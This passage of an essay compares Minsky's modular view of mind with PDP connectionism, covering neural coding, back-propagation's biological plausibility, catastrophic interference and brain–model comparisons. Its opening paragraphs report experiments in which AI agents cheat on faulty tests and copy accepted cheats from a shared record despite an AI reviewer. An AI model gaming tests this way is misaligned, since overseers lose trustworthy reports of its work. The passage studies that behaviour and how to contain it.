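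Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. In Minsky's terms, the reviewer was a suppressor, which blocks a bad action, but the team needed a censor to stop the idea from reaching other agents.

Limiting what passed from one agent to the next worked better. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the figure was 39 percent, so most of the difference disappeared. Minsky argued for barriers between agencies that do different jobs. Vaid's results suggest that barriers are also useful between agents that do the same job, since copies are likely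 to be susceptible to the same cheats.

Insulation has the drawback that Minsky foresaw, because it blocks useful work and warnings along with cheats. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest agent and to 2 with two warnings. Warnings helped much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent of agents then cheated despite a warning.

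The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In Vaid's largest experiment, networks of 256 agents all ran the same OpenAI model, and cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. A team of models with different weaknesses might resist cheating better, but that experiment did not include one.

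## Does the brain work this way?

The PDP group wanted to explain how people think, so the success of artificial neural networks cannot settle whether the group was right. Neuroscientists can separately test its claims about how the brain encodes information, learns and remembers. The evidence that the brain uses distributed patterns is much stronger than the evidence that it uses back-propagation.

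### Patterns of activity and selective cells

In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that were reaching in different directions. Each neuron fired most for one preferred direction but also responded to many others, so the activity of a single neuron could not identify the movement. The researchers could work out the direction by treating each neuron as a vote for its preferred direction and adding up the votes:

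direction = Σᵢ (rᵢ − bᵢ) cᵢ

Here rᵢ is the neuron's firing rate, bᵢ is its average rate, and cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction. If four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, their rates during a reach 30 degrees above right might differ from average by 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The negative numbers reverse the left and down arrows, so the sum is 1.74 to the right and 1 upwards, which is 30 degrees above right. This is coarse coding, much as Hinton and colleagues described it in 1986.

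In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues looked for distributed patterns in human vision by scanning the brains of six people as they viewed pictures from eight categories, including faces, cats, houses and shoes. The researchers split each person's scans in half and compared the patterns of activity over part of the visual cortex. A category's pattern in one half was more like its own pattern in the other half than like a different category's in 96 percent of comparisons, while chance would give 50 percent. The figure was still 94 percent when they left out the places that responded most strongly to the categories being compared, so weaker responses also carry information about what a person is seeing.

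Such scans measure blood flow, and each point in the image covers hundreds of thousands of neurons. If one point contained 60 percent face neurons and 40 percent house neurons, and another contained the reverse, the pattern would distinguish faces from houses even if every neuron responded to only one of them. The scans also do not show that the rest of the brain uses the information researchers can extract.

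Recordings of single neurons avoid the first problem, and some of them look much more like a local code. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. One neuron responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to 80 other pictures. Another responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, and even to her written name.

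Researchers can't show a patient everything that might activate a neuron. The Aniston neuron, for example, later turned out to respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow too. In 2006 Stephen Waydo, Quiroga and colleagues estimated from similar recordings that a typical neuron in this region responds to about half a percent of the objects a person recognises. People recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them, and each object would activate more than a million neurons.

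Bowers, who defends local codes, replies that a neuron can stand for one thing and still respond to related things. But if every neuron stood for one of 10,000 things, only about 1 percent should respond to any of 100 pictures, and Quiroga and colleagues found responses in over 10 percent of the signals they recorded. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose pictures that the patients knew well and some signals came from several neurons. A sparse distributed code, in which few neurons are active at a time but each takes part in many patterns, still fits these results better than one neuron per concept.

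McClelland said on *The Emergent Mind*, a podcast from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, that "no one neuron ever really makes a difference". That is a little too strong, since rats can sometimes detect the stimulation of a single neuron in their cortex. But the claim probably holds for recognising an actress, if more than a million neurons respond to her.

### Specialised regions

Whether brain regions are selective is a separate question from whether single neurons are. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described an area on the underside of the brain that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Haxby's results suggested that this area also carries some information about other objects. But when Josef Parvizi and colleagues at Stanford passed a weak current through a patient's face area in 2012, the patient reported that the doctor's face had turned into somebody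 else's, while other objects hardly changed. So the area seems to matter mainly for faces, even if its activity also carries other information.

Inside such a region, the code can still be distributed. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded 205 neurons in the face areas of monkeys. They described each face by 50 numbers for its shape and appearance, and found that each neuron responded to one particular combination of these numbers. No neuron stood for an individual, but they could very accurately reconstruct the face the monkey was looking at from the responses of all the neurons together.

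Language also has its own regions. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues have shown that certain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond to sentences but very little to arithmetic, music or computer code. Strong evidence for this specialisation comes from people with severe damage to these areas, some of whom can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic and play chess.

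The PDP group had expected this combination of separate modules for very different kinds of content and distributed patterns within each module. Specialised regions are therefore compatible with distributed coding, and finding a distributed pattern does not show that the brain is one uniform network. The recordings also fit Minsky's belief in specialised agencies, but they do not support his view that each agency needs a different kind of representation.

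### Crick's objections to back-propagation

Francis Crick co-wrote a chapter on the anatomy of the cortex for the 1986 volumes. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he complained that most of these networks were "unrealistic in important respects". He thought it unlikely that the brain learned by back-propagation (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*, 2021).

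Neurons normally send activity forwards. The backward step is harder to reconcile with the brain, because a hidden unit's share of the error depends on the weights of its outgoing connections. In a brain, these connections are synapses at the far end of the neuron's axon, the fibre that carries its signals to other cells, and the neuron has no obvious way to detect their strength. Crick noted that backpropagation, taken literally, seems to need information to travel rapidly back along the axon. Chemical signals do travel that way, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, point out that they are orders of magnitude slower than the forward signals.

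A second set of fibres could carry the errors back instead. Their synapses would need the same strengths as the forward ones, and these strengths would have to keep matching as learning changed them. Stephen Grossberg called this the weight transport problem. Many areas of the brain do have connections in both directions, but nobody believes that their strengths match so exactly.

Hinton's lecture slides at the University of Toronto give three "obvious reasons" why the brain cannot be doing back-propagation. The brain lacks the matching connections, neurons send brief spikes instead of exact numbers, and they would have to send two different kinds of signal, their activity forwards and an error backwards. Hinton nevertheless urged his audience to have faith that evolution had found an efficient way to improve the features in one layer to benefit the next.

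Dopamine, a chemical the brain releases when things go better than expected, is a simpler teaching signal. But it reaches huge numbers of neurons at once, without a separate signal for each. If 1,000 neurons vary their activity at random and contribute equally to the result, each accounts for about a thousandth of the variation in reward. Detecting whether one neuron was helping would take on the order of 1,000 attempts, and more in a larger network.

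### Feedback that does not have to match

Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that the backward weights need not match the forward ones. In their method, feedback alignment, the error passes back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually align with them.

A chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output shows how this can happen. All the units are linear, the input and the target are both 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first weight starts at 0.1 and the second at −0.2. Back-propagation would multiply the error by the second weight before changing the first. Feedback alignment instead multiplies it by a fixed number, here +1, which has the wrong sign.

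| Updates | First weight | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The first update makes the output slightly worse, but it also makes the hidden unit more active. The only way to raise the output is then to make the second weight positive. After two updates, the second weight has the same sign as the feedback, so the feedback now pushes the first weight in the right direction.

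In a larger network, the feedback helps as long as its signal is less than 90 degrees away from back-propagation's. In experiments by Lillicrap and colleagues, this angle started near 90 degrees and shrank, though never to zero. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for back-propagation. When the researchers removed half the forward and half the feedback connections at random, feedback alignment's error rate was still only 2.4 percent.

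Handwritten digits are an easy test. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Hinton, tried feedback alignment and another alternative to back-propagation on photographs. Both did significantly worse than back-propagation, although the researchers wanted such methods to succeed.

Feedback weights that also learn do much better. Suppose a forward weight and the feedback weight between the same two neurons always receive the same change, and both then lose 1 percent of their value. The shared change cancels out of the difference between them, so the difference shrinks by 1 percent each time. After 500 updates, less than 1 percent of the original difference remains, although neither synapse has any information about the other's strength. John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed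 this principle in 1994. In 2019 Mohamed Akrout, Lillicrap and colleagues used it and nearly matched back-propagation on a large collection of photographs. Weight transport is therefore a much weaker objection than it was in 1989.

In 2020 Lillicrap, Hinton and others proposed an answer to the problem of two kinds of signal. Feedback could push a neuron's activity towards a value that would have produced a better result. The neuron could then use the change in its activity as the error, without having to send a separate error signal. For example, if feedback raises a neuron's activity from 0.5 to 0.6, the neuron strengthens its active inputs in proportion to the difference of 0.1.

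Yoshua Bengio's group worked out one version in 2017. Its network settles into a stable state, receives a small push at the output towards the correct answer, and settles again. The difference between the two states contains the information needed to reduce the error. The method brings back the two-way processing of the early PDP models, which transformers have largely dropped.

Quanta Magazine describes other candidates. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below, and the prediction errors drive learning. The resulting weight changes can be very close to those of back-propagation, but the network has to go back and forth many times for each change, which may take too long in an animal. Pieter Roelfsema's group combined dopamine with an attention signal that marks the neurons responsible for an action. Their networks learned two to three times more slowly than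 with back-propagation. Both proposals show that a brain could do something similar to back-propagation, but they are not evidence that it does.

### Teaching signals in mouse neurons

Researchers have long suspected that pyramidal neurons, the most common neurons in the cortex, keep ordinary input separate from feedback. These neurons have two sets of dendrites, the branches that receive input. The lower set could receive the ordinary input and the upper set feedback from other areas. *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites, describes how a mismatch between the two could serve as an error for that neuron alone.

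The best direct evidence so far is an experiment on mice that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in March 2026. Researchers normally can't tell whether a neuron received the right teaching signal, because they don't know what the neuron contributes to the task. Mark Harnett, Valerio Francioni and colleagues solved this problem by choosing the contribution themselves. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a display, and the mouse received a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less active.

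The mice learned to do this within a week. During learning, the two groups of neurons received opposite signals in their dendrites, as expected if each neuron gets its own error signal. When the researchers suppressed these dendritic signals, the mice failed to learn.

A signal that is the same for every neuron, like dopamine, cannot explain this result. The experiment is weaker evidence for back-propagation in particular, because feedback alignment and most of the other proposals would also give each neuron its own signal. The recorded neurons also controlled the display directly, so they resembled output units. Back-propagation is distinctive in how it trains hidden units, which affect the result only through other units. Testing whether the brain trains hidden units this way would require tracing errors through at least one more stage. Suppressing the dendrites may also have disturbed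 more than the teaching signal. Other experiments on mice have found dendritic signals that reflect surprise but not whether a neuron should become more or less active.

Theorists have produced more detailed models. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulate several cortical areas in which some pyramidal cells represent information and others represent errors. Their circuit carries out back-propagation and takes account of recent physiological findings. But *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* points out that researchers do not know how the brain uses the outcome of an action to adjust the right neurons. The 2025 survey *The brain as a blueprint* also treats the question as open, and the mouse experiment has only partly answered it.

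A better test might compare learning rules directly. Daniel Yamins and colleagues at Stanford analysed 1,056 artificial networks and found that they could identify a network's learning rule from how the activity of some of its units changed over time. They hope to make similar measurements in monkeys.

### Hinton on digital and biological learning

For decades Hinton expected better learning methods to come from understanding the brain. He has since concluded that back-propagation may be better than whatever the brain uses. He told StarTalk (2026) that a person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for about 2 billion seconds, or 50,000 connections per second of life. A large language model has only about a trillion connections but gets thousands of times more experience than a person. Back-propagation is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections, whereas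 a brain has to learn as much as possible from each experience. Hinton sees this as one reason to think that the brain uses something else.

Seconds are a crude measure of experience, since a second of vision contains far more information than a word. Genes also determine part of the brain's wiring, so the brain doesn't have to learn all of its connections. Still, the two problems are different enough that the best method for one may not be the best for the other.

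Hinton also argues that digital networks can share knowledge more easily than brains can. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he calls biological learning "mortal" because knowledge that depends on the peculiarities of one brain is lost when that brain dies. A teacher can pass it on only by getting a student to imitate the teacher's answers, which is slow. Identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different data and then combine what they learned by averaging their weight changes. Hinton concludes that large digital networks are probably "far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains.

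Copying is a real advantage, and companies rely on it whenever they train a model on thousands of chips, but it does not show that the learning rule inside each copy is better. Hinton also argues that back-propagation scales better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware, but nobody can compare it with the brain's procedure, which is still unknown. His conclusion is compatible with McClelland's point that people learn from far less data, because a person may get more from each example while a machine learns more in total.

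### Catastrophic interference

People can learn a new fact without losing old ones, which early PDP networks often could not do. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it got them all right, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. Its accuracy on the first set collapsed almost as soon as it started on the second. They also simulated a 1959 experiment in which people learned pairs of words and then learned new partners for the same first words. The people still remembered about half of the original pairs, whereas the network lost all of them long before it mastered the new ones.

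McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference. It happens because a network uses the same weights to store different facts. Suppose a network has learned that dogs may bite. "Dog" turns on units 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with a weight of 0.25 to the output, so the output is 1. The network then learns that a toy dog, on units 1, 2, 3 and 5, does not bite. Its output for the toy is 0.75, so the learning rule lowers the weight from each of the four active units by a quarter of that, or about 0.19. The output for the toy is now 0, but the output for "dog" has fallen from 1 to 0.44.

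The weights can represent both facts, because units 4 and 5 distinguish the two animals. If training alternates between them, each correction undoes less of the one before. After nine more rounds, the output for "dog" is 0.997 and the output for the toy is still 0. The failure therefore comes from learning one thing at a time, and mixing old and new examples prevents it. But old experiences do not happen again every time someone learns something new.

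### Two systems for memory

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argued that the brain solves this problem with two learning systems. One is the hippocampus and nearby areas. The other is the neocortex, the folded outer layer that does most of the work of perception and thought. On their account:

1. An experience produces a pattern of activity in the neocortex, and the hippocampus stores a record of it quickly by changing its own synapses.
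2. The hippocampus later reinstates the pattern in the neocortex, for example during recall or sleep.
3. Each reinstatement changes the synapses of the neocortex a little. Other experiences, old and new, come in between, as in the alternating training above.
4. After many such changes, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

The theory explains a strange pattern of memory loss in a patient known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampal system on both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterward, H.M. could hardly form new memories of facts or events. He also lost many memories from the period before the operation, but his intelligence and older memories seemed intact. This suggests that the hippocampus is not the permanent store. McClelland and colleagues note that the transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex can take 15 years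 or more, and argue that the neocortex has to learn this slowly to find what many experiences have in common.

The hippocampus can learn fast because its codes overlap little. If each memory turns on a random half of the neurons, two memories share half of their active neurons. If each turns on 1 percent, they share only 1 percent of them, so storing one barely disturbs the other. The highly selective neurons Quiroga found came from this part of the brain, where the theory predicts sparse codes, so they are poor evidence that the whole brain uses such codes.

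Recordings from rats support reinstatement. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that hippocampal neurons that had been active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again while it slept. Other findings have complicated the theory. Vivid memories of particular events may always need the hippocampus, even decades later. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues showed that rats that already knew where several flavours of food were hidden could learn the locations of new flavours in a single trial, and two days later no longer needed the hippocampus to remember them. McClelland accepted that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it already knows. *An Introduction to Connectionist Theories of Semantic Cognition* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2026), the summary of his lectures, includes this in its account of the current theory.

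With this theory, the PDP group explained its networks' worst failure by proposing that the brain has separate, specialised systems. This was a real concession to Minsky, who had argued that parts with conflicting needs should be kept apart. The group had already accepted separate modules for different kinds of content, but these two systems deal with the same experience and differ in how they learn. McClelland and colleagues still explained both systems with weighted connections and distributed patterns, so they conceded much less about what the brain's modules are made of.

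Catastrophic interference still affects current models. Further training on one narrow kind of text can damage a language model's other abilities. Developers usually mix in older material, in line with the theory. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues continued training a 10-billion-parameter model on a mix of 95 percent new text and 5 percent old text. With a suitable schedule of learning rates, it did about as well as a model trained from scratch on the old and new collections together. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that models forgot less when they learned a new task by reinforcement learning on their own answers than when they imitated answers from elsewhere, even if they ended up equally good at the task.

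In everyday use, most language models avoid the problem by not changing their weights. What a user says stays in the current text, or in notes that a program adds to later prompts. This temporary storage resembles the fast-learning system in McClelland's theory, but the models have no routine way to turn those notes gradually into lasting knowledge.

### Predicting brain activity

Language models can also be compared directly with the brain. Researchers give a person in a scanner and a model the same sentences, then fit a formula that predicts the person's brain response from a weighted sum of the model's activations. They test the formula on sentences that they left out. Because brain recordings are noisy, they usually divide the correlation r by the highest correlation that the noise would allow:

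score = r / ceiling

If r is 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.32, the score is 94 percent, but the prediction accounts for only 9 percent (0.30²) of the variation in the recordings. A high score therefore means that the model predicts most of what can be predicted from those data, which may be a small part of what the brain was doing.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The best, a version of GPT-2, scored close to 100 percent on two sets but much lower on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better, which the team took as evidence that the brain's language system is built for prediction. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth disagreed. They found that the model layers best at predicting the next word matched the brain less well than other layers. Perhaps next-word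 prediction produces features that are useful for many purposes, including whatever the brain is doing.

Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2024. In one of the most popular data sets, people read short passages sentence by sentence. Brain signals drift slowly, so if researchers fit the formula to the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage, it can predict the response to the third merely because people read it at about the same time. With this split, a simple measure of closeness in time beat the language models. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentence length and position explained all of the success of an untrained GPT-2. Simple features, including the meanings of individual words, explained much of the success of the trained one. As Guest and Martin warned, we can learn little about the mechanism from a good correlation alone.

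A harder test is to use a model to control the brain's response. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues fitted a formula based on GPT-2 to five people's responses to 1,000 sentences, then used it to find new sentences that should strongly excite or quieten the language areas. In other people, the sentences chosen to excite these areas produced responses 86 percent stronger than ordinary sentences did, while those chosen to quieten them produced responses 98 percent weaker. The quietening sentences were plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch", and the exciting ones were odd in grammar or meaning. Drift in the scanner can't explain this, because both the sentences and the people were new. The model can therefore help predict how strongly these areas respond to a sentence, although the brain could produce those responses through a different mechanism.

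Models do not keep getting more like the brain as they improve. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight models through training and found that their match with the brain's language areas levelled off early, around the time they learned grammar, while their knowledge and reasoning continued to improve. This fits Fedorenko's evidence that the language areas do not do most of a person's thinking.

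### How much language a child hears

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. If a model needs that much text to learn grammar, it is a poor account of how children learn.

Language models need much less text to learn grammar than they are usually given. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has asked researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. The best ones choose the grammatical sentence in about 85 percent of carefully matched pairs, compared with about 89 percent for individual people. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues also found that a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words predicted brain responses about as well as one trained on far more. The additional text seems to improve mostly knowledge and reasoning.

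These small models still have an easier task than a child in some ways, because they receive text already divided into words or parts of words and usually go through it many times. But children have the advantage of being able to see what people are talking about and ask questions. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore between the ages of six months and two years. Given a word such as "ball", the network picked the right picture 62 percent of the time from a set of four, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So a small part of one child's experience is enough for a network to begin to connect words with things, though a two-year-old understands far more than that network did.
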